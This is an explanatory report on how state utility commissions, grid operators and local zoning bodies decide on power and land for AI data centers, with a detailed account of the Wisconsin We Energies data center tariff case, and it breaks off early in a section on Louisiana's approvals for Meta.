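# Electricity Rate and Zoning Disputes over Data Centers as Public Input on Frontier AI

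## Who decides on power and land for AI data centers

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the cooling equipment, power lines and backup generators that keep them running. Companies train and run frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in data centers that can use as much electricity as a large city. In the United States, the developer of such a site needs separate decisions from an electric utility, the state commission that regulates the utility, a regional grid operator under federal supervision, and a town or county government. Most of these bodies take public comments, and some can refuse the developer's request.

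In *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that once-quiet municipal meetings had filled with residents who wanted officials to reject data centers. Their complaints included electric bills, lost farmland, and the constant hum of servers. Observers disagree on whether such meetings also give the public a say over AI.

### Why frontier AI needs large sites

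The computation used to train a frontier model has grown about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a late-2025 report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. More efficient chips offset only part of this growth. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the efficiency gain at roughly 40% a year, while the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months.

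AI chips exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together. One Nvidia rack of 72 processors, a little over two meters high, draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in other data centers. This concentrates the demand at one point on the grid. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), while the city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. Epoch estimates data center capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about one in five estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

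Developers look for power first and can often choose among many places. Training doesn't strictly require one giant site. Epoch AI's review of the power demands of training notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, although companies still plan to build several multi-gigawatt data centers by 2030. The sites also don't have to be near their users, because a signal takes about a hundredth of a second to get from Texas to New York, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a long answer. A council that refuses a project may therefore only move it to another county, which is a problem for any claim that councils govern AI.

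At any site, a data center developer needs power lines, a substation and terms of supply from the local utility. It also needs a share of the region's generating capacity, so that enough power plants are available when demand is highest. Local law must also allow a data center on the land. Some developers rely less on the grid by burning gas on site, as OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, planned to do at first, but they then need an emissions permit.

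### What each body has to decide

An electric utility usually has a legal monopoly in its territory and in return must serve the customers there. The state utility commission (called the Public Service Commission or the Board of Public Utilities in some states) approves its rates, terms and large investments. Together, these commissions oversee $200 billion a year in spending, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Affordability and Climate Agendas Run Through State Regulators*. Much of their work concerns tariffs, which are the published rates and conditions of service for a class of customers.

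A commission must legally decide whether rates are just and reasonable. Rates should let the utility recover sensible costs and earn a fair return, but no more, and they should not shift one group's costs onto other ratepayers, the customers who pay regulated rates. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) sets out the financial questions this raises for a data center: whether the utility would have built the new line or plant without this customer, whether it was prudent to build on a forecast that may prove wrong, and who pays the stranded cost (the unpaid remainder of a plant or line) if the customer leaves or uses less than planned. Glosser's example of a clear answer is an Idaho law, due to take effect in July 2026, that requires a commission-approved contract for any new load above 50 MW. The contract must not harm other customers and must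 make the new customer pay its full share of the infrastructure.

Decisions about power depend little on what the customer uses the electricity for. At a roundtable summarized by NARUC (2026), the national association of state utility regulators, several participants preferred to define large customers by the characteristics of their load rather than by their type of business.

Generating capacity is handled regionally. PJM is the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, an area with about 67 million people. It is a private organization whose members, including utilities and power plant owners, vote on many of its rules. PJM forecasts the region's demand, including demand from data centers, and holds a capacity auction, in which power plants and other resources earn payments for being available in a future year. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC),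 which regulates wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, must find PJM's rules "just and reasonable." State rate cases use the same phrase, but for a market FERC asks whether the rules bring in adequate supply at a competitive price, without any seller abusing its market power. If demand grows, PJM's task is to find supply for it, regardless of which customers need the power.

A council decides how owners may use their land. It considers whether a use is compatible with its surroundings and the community's plan, and it can weigh noise, traffic, water and building size. It needs land-use grounds like these to refuse a project, because a court may overturn a refusal based on something else, such as dislike of chatbots or fear of what a future model might do.

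### A 1,000 MW project from land option to operation

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center that draws 1,000 MW from the grid, on a group of farms in a PJM state where the utility owns both power plants and wires. If cooling and other overhead take the share that Epoch AI assumes for the largest operators, about 830 MW would reach the computers, close to what Stargate Abilene could draw in November 2026. The order of the steps varies, and several usually run at once.

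| Step | Who decides | How the public can enter | Who can refuse or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option on the land | Landowner and developer | No notice and no hearing | The landowner can refuse |
| Request for a connection | The utility, with PJM for the high-voltage grid | Usually no notice of a single request | The utility can set conditions; the developer can complain to regulators |
| Rezoning | Planning board, then council | Public notice; anyone may speak; questioning of witnesses only in some court-like hearings | The council can refuse; the developer or affected neighbors can sue |
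| Electric rates and new power plants | Utility commission | Anyone may comment; intervenors may file evidence and question witnesses | The commission can reject or amend the filing; parties can appeal to a court |
| Generating capacity | PJM, under rules that FERC approves | No notice of a single project; anyone may comment at FERC on changes to the rules | FERC can reject the rules; parties can ask for a rehearing and then sue |
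| Air permit and construction | State environmental agency and local building officials | Comment period on large emission permits | The agency can refuse; the applicant or affected residents can appeal |

The option gives the developer the right to buy the farms later at an agreed price. It is a private contract, and the buyer may be a company that nobody in the township has heard of. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026), a report from the California Institute of Technology, describes how nondisclosure agreements and opaque ownership structures can keep even basic features of a project obscure until officials have made the major decisions. Kassir explains that developers work this way because they must coordinate many specialists on short timelines, and every outside question can cause delay. Officials may still learn of a project early. Levy reported that state, county, city and utility staff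 in Hermantown, Minnesota, had known of a proposed campus for a year before residents found out.

While the option runs, the developer asks the utility for power, and engineers study which lines and substations the load would require. Many of these requests never lead to a data center. Texas regulators told the NARUC roundtable of a queue of more than 200 gigawatts, much of it speculative, and in Ohio the queue shrank sharply once a utility required serious financial commitments in its tariff. A place on the grid is valuable even without a building, and a developer told Levy that firms worried about a zoning fight were considering selling their sites as soon as they had secured power.

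Regulators are still arguing over who sets the rules for connecting data centers to the grid. States have historically set them, and FERC had never claimed authority over the connection of retail customers before June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. That month, FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or change them. In October, it rejected most of PJM's plan for such loads. One part, which would have curtailed power to large customers that lacked matching new generation, intruded on state jurisdiction, Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). On November 16, PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection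 reforms at FERC*, 2026). To influence these rules, a resident would have had to follow a federal case about transmission before knowing that a data center was coming to the neighborhood.

For many residents, the zoning hearing is the first real chance to influence a project, but it may never take place. Kassir notes that in many jurisdictions, old industrial zoning permits data centers by right, so a project that meets existing standards needs little or no discretionary approval. The farms in this example do need rezoning, and the township must announce a hearing. In *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, Miklian (2026) matched 2,191 projects to local policy records and found 15 counties where reporters had published the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, with a median notice of 12 days. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, reporters had covered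 it in 60% of the counties with at least three news outlets and in 40% of those with fewer.

Anyone may speak at the hearing, usually for a few minutes, and nobody has to reply. What speakers can achieve depends on timing. Miklian points out that before a council grants permits, it is deciding whether to allow the development at all, while afterward the discussion tends to be limited to the terms. A refusal may not be final. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recounts how officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a site for OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, and the town of 3,000 settled and let the project go forward. A state can also take the decision away from local government, which lawyers call preemption. West Virginia cut local zoning powers over data centers in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, while a similar bill in New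 Hampshire failed in May 2026.

The utility meanwhile files a tariff, a contract or a plan for a new power plant with the commission, which opens a docket, a numbered case with its own filings, testimony and orders. The procedure resembles a trial. Residents can submit comments, while intervenors, the parties the commission admits to the case, can also demand documents, file expert evidence and question the utility's witnesses. The commission must base its order on the record, which is the evidence and comments formally before it. Intervening takes lawyers and money, so most intervenors are consumer advocates, industrial customers and environmental groups. The utility and the main parties often settle before the hearing. At the NARUC roundtable, regulators from Florida and Virginia described data center operators making joint proposals, and participants raised the concern that consumer and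 environmental groups might lack adequate representation in such negotiations.

State utility commissions can make data centers expensive, but according to Minnesota's commission, none oversaw their siting as of January 2026. Virginia's commission told the roundtable that once it has established the need for a transmission line, it mostly decides the route and treats the data center's connection as given. Both states were considering bills to give their commissions a role in siting, which neither commission wanted. The push in Minnesota seemed to come largely from people who hoped a state body would override local opposition, while in Virginia it came from opponents who hoped a state body would reject data centers.

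PJM's markets don't identify the project by name and count it only as part of a demand forecast. Ratepayers far away may later notice its effect as a small part of a higher bill. Anyone can comment when FERC considers PJM's rules. FERC said its staff reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments before the June orders.

A site this size takes around two years to build. Once the data center is running, the township can still enforce noise limits and the commission will revisit electric rates in later cases, but neither ordinarily reconsiders whether the site should exist. Kassir writes that a community's leverage falls sharply once a project has its approvals and the utility has committed to serve it.

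### Two views of what these decisions are about

Some observers see local disputes over data centers as the way Americans now get a say over AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centers "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself". The argument is that a handful of executives make the important choices about the technology, and a building is the part of it that people can see and vote against. Brookings cites a count by the monitoring group Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

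CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators*, a New York University report that draws on interviews in 12 states, finds that utility commissions shape where, how and whether companies build data centers through rules, rates, permits, planning and advice. It urges people who work on AI policy to take part in the commissions' cases. Its co-author Scott Babwah Brennen said in Pluribus News' *Public utility commissions under microscope as proxy AI regulators* that commissions have become "important, if indirect, regulators of AI". Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) goes further and treats a moratorium, a temporary ban on new applications or approvals, as leverage to force democratic control of the technology.

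The opposing view is that these bodies decide bills and land use but have little effect on AI itself. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that fighting a data center may feel like the only tangible way to express concern about AI. They suspect that this suits the companies, which can tolerate losing a good share of their proposals and would rather argue about buildings than about how schools, hospitals and law offices use their products. They also think that opponents win mostly against speculative, early-stage plans, and that demand for huge sites may fall as models get smaller. They instead propose state regulation of AI, a tax on AI computation and limits on corporate money in politics.

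The official documents give this second view some support. FERC's announcement of its June orders mentions the global race on artificial intelligence as a reason to connect data centers faster. The five reforms FERC asks for deal with studies, costs, on-site generation and transmission service. The regulators at the NARUC roundtable named affordability as the main public concern in most states. Their account is weak evidence about what people think of AI, since anyone who writes to a utility regulator has good reason to write about the bill. Brookings infers the larger worry from news reports and does not count what residents said.

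Both sides could agree on how a rate case or a rezoning works. They disagree about whether a decision is about AI if it changes how much computing power companies can build but AI is not among the reasons given for it.

### Five tests of public deliberation

Political theorists set fairly demanding standards for public decision-making by discussion. Joshua Cohen's 1989 essay *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* tied a decision's legitimacy to free and reasoned agreement among equals. In *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson made giving reasons central and added that citizens must be able to understand them. John Dryzek asked that deliberation be authentic, inclusive and consequential. Robert Dahl, who theorized about democracy more broadly, insisted that citizens need a chance to learn what is at stake and must control the agenda.

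Public deliberation, on this basis, is decision-making in which affected people exchange reasons on the question at issue and the exchange can change the outcome. Five tests make that concrete enough to apply to a zoning hearing or a rate case:

1. Affected people can take part. A right to speak counts for less if the hearing is at noon on a workday, or if only a party with a lawyer can question the witnesses.
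2. The information they need is available. It has to arrive before the decision, in a form that an outsider can use.
3. The question is on the agenda. People may say what they like in three minutes at a microphone, but the body must be able to treat the point as relevant to its decision.
4. Participants give reasons and get answers. A long queue of speakers before a silent board does not pass.
5. The outcome can change. Officials have the power to decide otherwise, and have not already committed themselves.

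These are matters of degree, and a proceeding can do well on one and badly on another. A commission case may produce hundreds of pages of reasons and replies among a dozen parties while the public stays away. CSMaP observes that commission hearings, though often public, sit behind "clunky websites, obtuse proceeding names, and arcane rules". The third test is awkward to apply to AI because a body can stop a data center without ever having AI on its agenda. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a framework for AI governance, is more generous and treats the local approval of an AI data center as an instance of AI governance. It asks whether the people who live with the site's local burdens, which it lists as demand for water and power and any rise in their bills, can find out about them, contest them and get them put right.

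It may also be unfair to expect a township board to pass all five tests alone. Jane Mansbridge and others have argued since the late 1990s for judging a "deliberative system" as a whole, with different bodies doing different parts of the work. A protest can be one-sided and still draw attention to an issue, an expert agency can establish the facts, and a legislature can weigh the arguments and decide. David Owen and Graham Smith objected in 2015 that a system could count as deliberative even if citizens hardly deliberate anywhere in it. Mansbridge and her colleagues had already identified a related failure, which they called decoupling, in which good reasons from one part of the system never reach the others. A zoning board can do nothing about a farmer's warning that AI will take people's jobs, but on the systemic view the warning still contributes to deliberation if it reaches a legislature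 or agency that can act on it.

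## Wisconsin's utility commission sets rates for data centers

In March 2025, We Energies, Wisconsin's largest investor-owned utility, asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve a special tariff for "Very Large Customers", which would set what data centers pay for power. The three commissioners voted on April 24, 2026, after expert testimony, a public hearing and more than 2,000 public comments. They approved the tariff but rewrote most of its main terms, largely as consumer advocates had asked. The case did not cover whether Wisconsin should have the data centers.

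### What We Energies proposed

We Energies began work on the tariff when Microsoft announced its plans for southeastern Wisconsin, according to WisBusiness' *Customer advocates seeking changes to We Energies' data center rate proposal*. The tariff would cover Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, south of Milwaukee, and a campus in Port Washington, north of the city, that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI. The Port Washington project also led to a local referendum. Its first phase is 1.3 gigawatts, enough for roughly a million Wisconsin homes, according to Kiefer's *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules* (2026). The two sites could double the utility's demand by 2030, according to testimony cited in Wisconsin Public Radio's *PSC Analysts Say We Energies' Data Center Rates Pose Risks to Customers* (2026), and We Energies was preparing to spend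 $19.3 billion on new generation over five years.

A utility traditionally spreads the cost of a new power plant over all its customers. With data centers this large, households would pay for plants they didn't need. We Energies therefore proposed two linked rates, described by the law firm Fredrikson (2026). The Very Large Customer rate charges a data center for energy purchases, transmission, and the substations and local lines dedicated to it. Under the Bespoke Resources rate, the data center "subscribes" to and pays for a new power plant, or a share of one, that the utility assigns to it.

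The plants need separate approval, which the utility was seeking while the tariff was pending. The *Application Foundry Ridge Energy Center* (2025) called natural gas generation vital for reliability and said the project would probably be a Bespoke Resource.

A data center could subscribe to a plant in two ways. Under the "full-benefits" option, it would pay all the plant's costs and receive all of its power and any income from selling the surplus. Under the "capacity-only" option, it would pay 75% of the plant's fixed costs, while other customers paid the remaining 25% and all fuel costs. In return, the other customers would receive the revenue from selling the plant's electricity on the Midwest market. For a gas plant with $1 billion in fixed costs, the other customers would pay $250 million plus fuel, and would gain financially only if the sales revenue exceeded that total.

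Tom Content, director of the Citizens Utility Board (CUB), a nonprofit that represents Wisconsin ratepayers, told a panel that We Energies had first negotiated the framework without customer advocates. VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators* names Vantage and Microsoft as the companies We Energies negotiated with.

### How a large-load tariff works

We Energies proposed a large-load tariff, which utilities write for customers big enough to need their own power plants or high-voltage lines. *The state of large load rate design*, by CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, describes how utilities lost such customers between the 1970s and the 1990s, when factories and mills closed and left behind equipment built for a single customer. The remaining customers often paid for it. Data centers carry a similar risk because their owners can move most of what they buy. CoBank cites a McKinsey forecast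 of nearly $7 trillion in data center investment worldwide by 2030, with about 65% going to servers, storage and other movable equipment.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant for one data center and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years. A large-load tariff protects its other customers in several ways:

- **Size threshold.** Customers above a certain demand must use the tariff. CoBank found thresholds from 1 MW to 500 MW, with an average of around 50 MW. If the line is too high, a developer can build just below it and pay ordinary rates.
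- **Assignment of the plant.** The data center pays for the plant through its own bill. Without this, the $1 billion would go into the rates that everyone pays.
- **Minimum payment.** The data center pays for most of the power it reserved even if it uses less. With a typical minimum of 80%, a customer that reserves 500 MW and uses 300 MW pays for 400 MW.
- **Contract length.** After ten years, the data center has paid for only a third of the plant, so a ten-year contract leaves two-thirds of the cost exposed.
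- **Exit fee.** A customer that leaves after those ten years owes the remaining $667 million.
- **Collateral.** A bankrupt customer can't pay an exit fee. The utility therefore asks for cash, or for a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer doesn't.

We Energies had included most of these protections. A customer that closed its data center early would owe the remaining book value of any plant that the utility couldn't put to another use. Fredrikson reports that the obligation to pay for a plant lasted for the plant's life, or 20 years for wind and solar, although the service agreement ran for ten. Under these terms, the utility's other customers had protection even after year ten. The dispute was about who could stay outside the tariff, which costs it left out, and what would happen if a data center company ran out of money.

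### Staff and intervenors test the proposal

The commission's analysts found some of these gaps. In testimony that Wisconsin Public Radio reported in January 2026, utility auditor Andrew Field warned that income from the energy market depends on volatile prices. If data centers used less power than expected or left the state, other customers could pay for the capacity-only plants and their fuel without enough revenue to offset the cost. Another analyst, Tyler Meulemans, testified that a ten-year term would not recover all the utility's costs.

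CUB and a coalition of clean energy groups wanted data centers to pay the full cost of new plants. CUB also asked for longer contracts, stronger financial guarantees and a threshold lower than 500 MW. Its chief economist, Steve Kihm, pointed out that the energy trader Enron still had a BBB credit rating a year before its 2001 bankruptcy, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies asks Wisconsin regulators to ease data center credit standards* (2026). State Representative Adam Neylon also filed testimony against the proposal. In *We Energies Proposal Would Harm Residential & Small Business Ratepayers*, he objected that most states apply such tariffs starting at 70 to 100 MW or lower.

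We Energies responded that charging data centers the ordinary industrial rate would be worse. Richard Stasik, a vice president of its parent company, testified that doing so could raise residential bills by 5% immediately. The company also offered a "safety valve" that would change the 75–25 split if a plant cost more than projected. This protected customers from construction overruns but not from the risk Field had raised, that the market revenue might not come.

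### What residents said, and what the judge could consider

The commission held its public hearing online on February 10, 2026. Dozens of people testified over more than three hours, and Wisconsin Examiner's *Wisconsin PSC Public Hearing on Data Centers Draws Public Outcry* (2026) reports that the vast majority opposed the structure of the tariff. Speakers repeatedly raised the utility's 500 MW threshold. Charles Hasenohrl, from Pleasant Prairie, called it "at least an order of magnitude too high" and suggested a limit below 50 MW. The first phase of Microsoft's campus would need 450 MW, so it would not have reached the threshold by itself.

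Other speakers worried about gas plants. Jonathan Patz, a professor of health and the environment at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that pollution from burning fossil fuels for the data centers would spread as far as Chicago and western Michigan. WisPolitics' *Residents raise concerns on data center rate proposal* (2026) adds that some speakers doubted the promised jobs, and quotes a resident, Dale Gable, who felt that "we are being railroaded." The few supporters were mostly from labor unions. Jim Meyer, of an electrical workers' local, expected thousands of construction jobs. He also argued that the tariff was fair because his local's members pay electric bills too, and the tariff would make the companies that needed new plants pay for them.

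Michael Newmark, the administrative law judge who ran the hearing, explained that the commission had to judge only the "reasonableness of the rates, terms, and conditions of electric service" in the proposal, not whether Wisconsin should commit fully to data centers. Speakers could talk about anything they liked, but the commissioners could use their comments only to decide that question of reasonableness.

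State law narrowed the question further. The environmental group Clean Wisconsin (2026) explained in a filing that the commission can approve a market-based rate only if it finds that the rate will not harm the utility's shareholders or customers who are not on that rate. A resident's fear of a higher bill was therefore relevant to the legal test. Patz's warning about air pollution did not concern harm to people as ratepayers, though the claim that solar and wind were cheaper than gas came closer to doing so.

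The same limit applied to written comments. The NAACP's *Comment regarding 6630-TE-113* (2026) opposed the tariff on behalf of several organizations and complained that companies had planned many data centers without input from the communities around them. The commission had no power to fix that. It regulates the utilities that must serve data centers, but it "does not regulate the permitting, construction, or operations of data center facilities", according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026).

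The legislature can decide whether to encourage the industry, and it had already done so with a sales tax exemption for data centers in the 2023–25 state budget. The exemption will cost more than $2 billion in revenue, according to a state projection reported by PBS Wisconsin. Bills to regulate data centers had stalled by the time of the hearing. Democrats won control of the legislature in November 2026, and their leaders plan new rules but do not favor a moratorium, according to WisBusiness' *MON AM News* (2026).

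### The commission's changes

At a meeting that lasted more than six hours, the commissioners voted unanimously to approve the tariff with changes. They issued the written order on May 21. WisPolitics and the commission's announcement describe most of the terms, but the credit rule is in the written order.

| Term | We Energies' proposal | Commission's decision | Who had pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
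| Size threshold | 500 MW | 100 MW, and mandatory | CUB, Neylon, residents |
| Cost of new plants | Data center pays 100%, or 75% with the capacity-only option | Data center pays 100% | Staff raised the risk; CUB, clean energy groups and residents asked for full payment |
| Contract length | 10 years | 15 years | Staff, CUB, Sierra Club |
| Minimum payment for transmission | Data center pays the usual charges | Charge based on projected or actual use, whichever is higher | Staff wrote the change; intervenors and the public pushed the issue |
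| Collateral | Credit standard of BBB; utility can waive collateral | Standard of A-; utility loses its discretion to waive | CUB |
| Early exit | Data center pays what remains of the plants' cost | Duty to pay for the plants kept | None needed |
| Clean energy | Limits on how much a data center can use | Limits removed | Clean Wisconsin |
| Reporting | Less extensive | New reports on the tariff and on agreements with data centers | Clean Wisconsin and other intervenors |

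Explaining the main changes, Commissioner Marcus Hawkins said that the capacity-only option left other customers "on the hook for 25% of something they may not need". According to the commission's announcement, the lower threshold brings smaller data centers under the tariff, which shields existing customers from more of the costs. Wisconsin Public Radio's *State Regulators Change We Energies' Data Center Rates to Protect Customers* (2026) reports that the new threshold, 100 MW, is also the size at which new power plants typically need the commission's approval. The commissioners kept parts of the original plan, such as some leeway for data centers to exceed their subscribed supply before paying a premium.

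Transmission costs were harder to assign to data centers. The American Transmission Company builds the high-voltage lines in the area and bills the utilities for them under federal rules. We Energies can't charge a data center for transmission until it draws power, so other customers pay for the new lines in the meantime. Hawkins estimated this cost at $63 million by 2027 and close to $100 million by 2028. The commissioners considered charging data centers immediately as if they were fully running, but feared this would intrude on federal authority. They settled for the minimum charge, which recovers the money faster once the data center is connected. Hawkins called it a "very minimal step in the right direction".

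### Did the hearing make a difference?

At the February hearing, Ted Kraig of Milwaukee asked whether testifying was "an exercise in futility". He said a thousand people could present the best evidence imaginable and We Energies would still get whatever it wanted. Several other speakers made the same complaint about earlier cases.

In this case, the prediction was mostly wrong. The commission lowered the threshold by four-fifths, removed an option the utility had defended for months, and imposed a transmission charge that We Energies had called "not founded in fact or precedent" in testimony. Even specialists had expected a smaller change. A few days before the vote, Fredrikson thought the commission would probably set the threshold between 250 and 500 MW.

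It is harder to say how much of this came from the residents. Staff and intervenors had made nearly all the winning arguments in January, before the hearing, in a form the commission could cite. On collateral, the written order refers to CUB's concerns. The best evidence for public influence concerns transmission costs, the issue over which the state commission had the least power. Hawkins doubted that We Energies and the transmission company would have moved on these costs without "the large and loud engagement on this topic" from intervenors and the public. By then, the two companies had agreed to ask federal regulators to divide the costs differently.

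Comments seem to have worked best when an intervenor made the same point with evidence. People who wanted the state to stop building gas plants got much less of what they wanted, although the commission did remove the limits on clean energy. Rejecting the tariff would not have kept the data centers out. The commission's chair, Summer Strand, said that they "can and will" operate in Wisconsin with or without a special rate. Without the tariff, the data centers would have received power on ordinary terms, which protected other customers less.

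We Energies and Microsoft both praised the decision. That may have been good public relations, but it also suggests that the companies could afford the full cost of their power.

### Oracle's challenge to the credit rule

One company, Oracle, objected. Its BBB credit rating fell short of the new standard, and it had not been a party to the case. In June 2026, We Energies, Vantage and another developer, Cloverleaf, asked the commission to reopen the case. They wanted easier terms for all companies with investment-grade ratings, which include BBB, and a waiver that would let Oracle rely on a guarantee from its parent company. Oracle expected to pay more than $100 million a year in fees for a letter of credit, according to E&E News' *Tech heavyweight Oracle challenges Wisconsin data center rules*.

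The utility's lawyers argued that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before its creditors lost anything, and that the power plants would still be useful to other customers after a bankruptcy. Clean Wisconsin replied that Oracle's shares had fallen by as much as 12% the day after the request, as investors worried about its spending on AI. It also cited a report that Oracle's free cash flow, the money left after investment, had been negative $23.7 billion in the past fiscal year. Wisconsin Watch reported that Oracle's debt was more than four times its equity, while the debt of other large data center operators was 80% of equity or less.

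AI therefore came up in the case as a reason a customer might fail to pay. Content, CUB's director, had raised the same worry in January, asking how anyone could know that people would still be talking about AI in three years. The commission could take this worry seriously because ratepayers would be left with the bill if the AI business collapsed. An argument that AI might succeed too well and put people out of work would have had no place in the order.

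The commission let the request lapse, and it failed automatically under state law on July 10, as Clean Wisconsin's *State Rejects Petition to Reopen AI Data Center Tariff Case* (2026) explains. Oracle had already sued in Ozaukee County Circuit Court on June 19. It claimed that the commission had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence for the rule, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026). The rating agency S&P then lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. On August 17, Oracle moved to drop the suit without giving a reason, according to Ziehm's *Port data center operator drops PSC lawsuit*.

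The credit rule remained in place, and the project went ahead. Kiefer reports that We Energies' chief executive had told investors that the rule did not threaten the Port Washington campus. The $100 million a year is less than 1% of the campus's $15 billion construction cost. An August decision may affect the schedule more. The commission made the transmission company restart a six-month application for the lines to the campus because the company had changed the design during the review.

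### Do data centers raise or lower other people's bills?

Commissioner Kristy Nieto said that existing customers should not pay "a single cent" to subsidize data centers. The utility industry often argues that data centers can even make everyone else's electricity cheaper.

The argument depends on fixed costs. For example, a utility that spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 20 million megawatt-hours would charge its customers $50 in fixed costs per megawatt-hour. If a data center buys another 5 million from plants the utility already has, the charge falls to $40. But if the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year on new plants and lines, and spreads the cost over everyone, the charge rises to $56. Other customers break even if the extra spending is $250 million a year. If the data center instead pays the whole $400 million itself and nothing toward the old system,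 other customers avoid the increase but still pay $50.

Whether a utility has spare capacity or must build more explains much of the disagreement in Wisconsin. Wisconsin Power and Light has more capacity than it needs, and it told the commission that serving a Meta data center would spread its existing costs over more sales. We Energies has to build new capacity. When it compared Oracle's terms with Meta's, Maria Chavez of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the Port Washington campus puts ratepayers at greater risk because it needs new, dedicated power sources. By removing the capacity-only option, the commission also gave up market revenue that other customers might have earned, but critics of the option, including the Sierra Club, thought removing it was safer.

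Regulators elsewhere have accepted parts of both arguments. The Michigan Public Service Commission said in *MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers* (2025) that data centers could benefit all customers by spreading fixed costs, but only with additional protections. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission says the extra revenue from very large customers will go toward the system costs of all customer classes. The Oregon Public Utility Commission was more concerned about indirect costs, since very large loads can make energy and equipment more expensive for everyone. It added a surcharge of one cent per kilowatt-hour for the largest data centers served by Portland General Electric, to fund programs that help residential customers.

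*Large Load Projects and Tariffs*, published by the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, lists $770 million in expected savings over 15 years from a Google data center in Indiana. This forecast comes from an industry that earns a return on what it builds. Stasik claimed that We Energies' original plan would save customers $1.5 billion, but that was relative to a future in which data centers paid ordinary industrial rates. Customers could "save" this amount and still pay more than they did before the data centers came.

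Chavez (2026) argues in *To Understand Rising Energy Costs in Wisconsin* that consumers in many parts of the country are already paying for data centers, but acknowledges that bills rise for many reasons. Hawkins is more specific, naming the lines and the year for the $63 million, but that figure was also a projection. We Energies also asked for a 9.2% increase in electric rates over two years, partly because of new generation for data centers. Kiefer (2026) reported in *We Energies customers face another rate hike* that in November the commission approved a smaller increase and limited the utility's profits on cost overruns. The increase does not prove that data centers shifted costs to households, since utilities have other expenses. But a promise that no costs will shift to households has to hold in every later rate case, when the utility and the commission divide shared costs again.

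The question remains unsettled nationally. NPR's Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, found it difficult to determine how much residential customers gain and what they pay for it. California has ordered its utility commission to investigate whether data centers shift costs to other customers and to publish the findings by January 1, 2027.

### How common these tariffs have become

Madison Gas and Electric, another Wisconsin utility, has proposed a data center rate that would also require collateral from developers with credit ratings below A-.

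The Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa), maintained by the Smart Electric Power Alliance and the North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center, contained 77 tariffs and service rules from 60 utilities in 36 states on March 31, 2026 (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026, *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*). State regulators had approved 51 of them, and 26 were pending. Regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years. About two-thirds of the tariffs and rules from 2025 have thresholds of 50 to 150 MW. Wisconsin's 100 MW threshold falls within that common range, while We Energies' original 500 MW threshold was well above it.

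The protections still vary. CoBank counted 33 of the 77 with a numerical minimum bill and 44 with extra collateral requirements. Some states now write the terms themselves instead of waiting for a utility to propose them. Pennsylvania's commission issued a model tariff in May 2026 to guide its utilities.

Most approved tariffs define large customers by load rather than industry, an approach several regulators at the NARUC roundtable preferred. CoBank explains that utilities write them this way to comply with state law and avoid claims of unfair discrimination.

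## Louisiana and Michigan approve contracts for single AI sites

A utility can negotiate a special contract with a single customer instead of applying a published tariff. Several regulators at the NARUC roundtable noted that such contracts are less visible to ratepayers and their advocates. In 2025, two state commissions granted approvals for very large AI sites with individually negotiated terms. Louisiana's commission approved Entergy Louisiana's plan to build gas plants for Meta's campus in Richland Parish, in the northeast of the state. Michigan's approved contracts for DTE Electric, the Detroit area's utility, to supply a campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, south of Ann Arbor. Both approvals included protections for other customers, but the public could read only part of the underlying agreements.

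### Three gas plants for Meta

Entergy applied on October 30, 2024, to build three gas plants totaling 2,262 MW, a high-voltage line, and substations. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) puts the plants' cost at $3.2 billion. Entergy's customer is formally Laidley, a Meta subsidiary, which would buy power under a 15-year agreement. According to News From The States, neither Meta nor Laidley participated directly in the commission's proceedings.

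Louisiana's rules normally require a utility to test the market before building its own plant. Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, told the commissioners that formal bidding would have added a year and that Meta needed power sooner. Entergy relied mainly on bids that its Texas affiliate had received for similar equipment, and invited construction bids only for the third plant.

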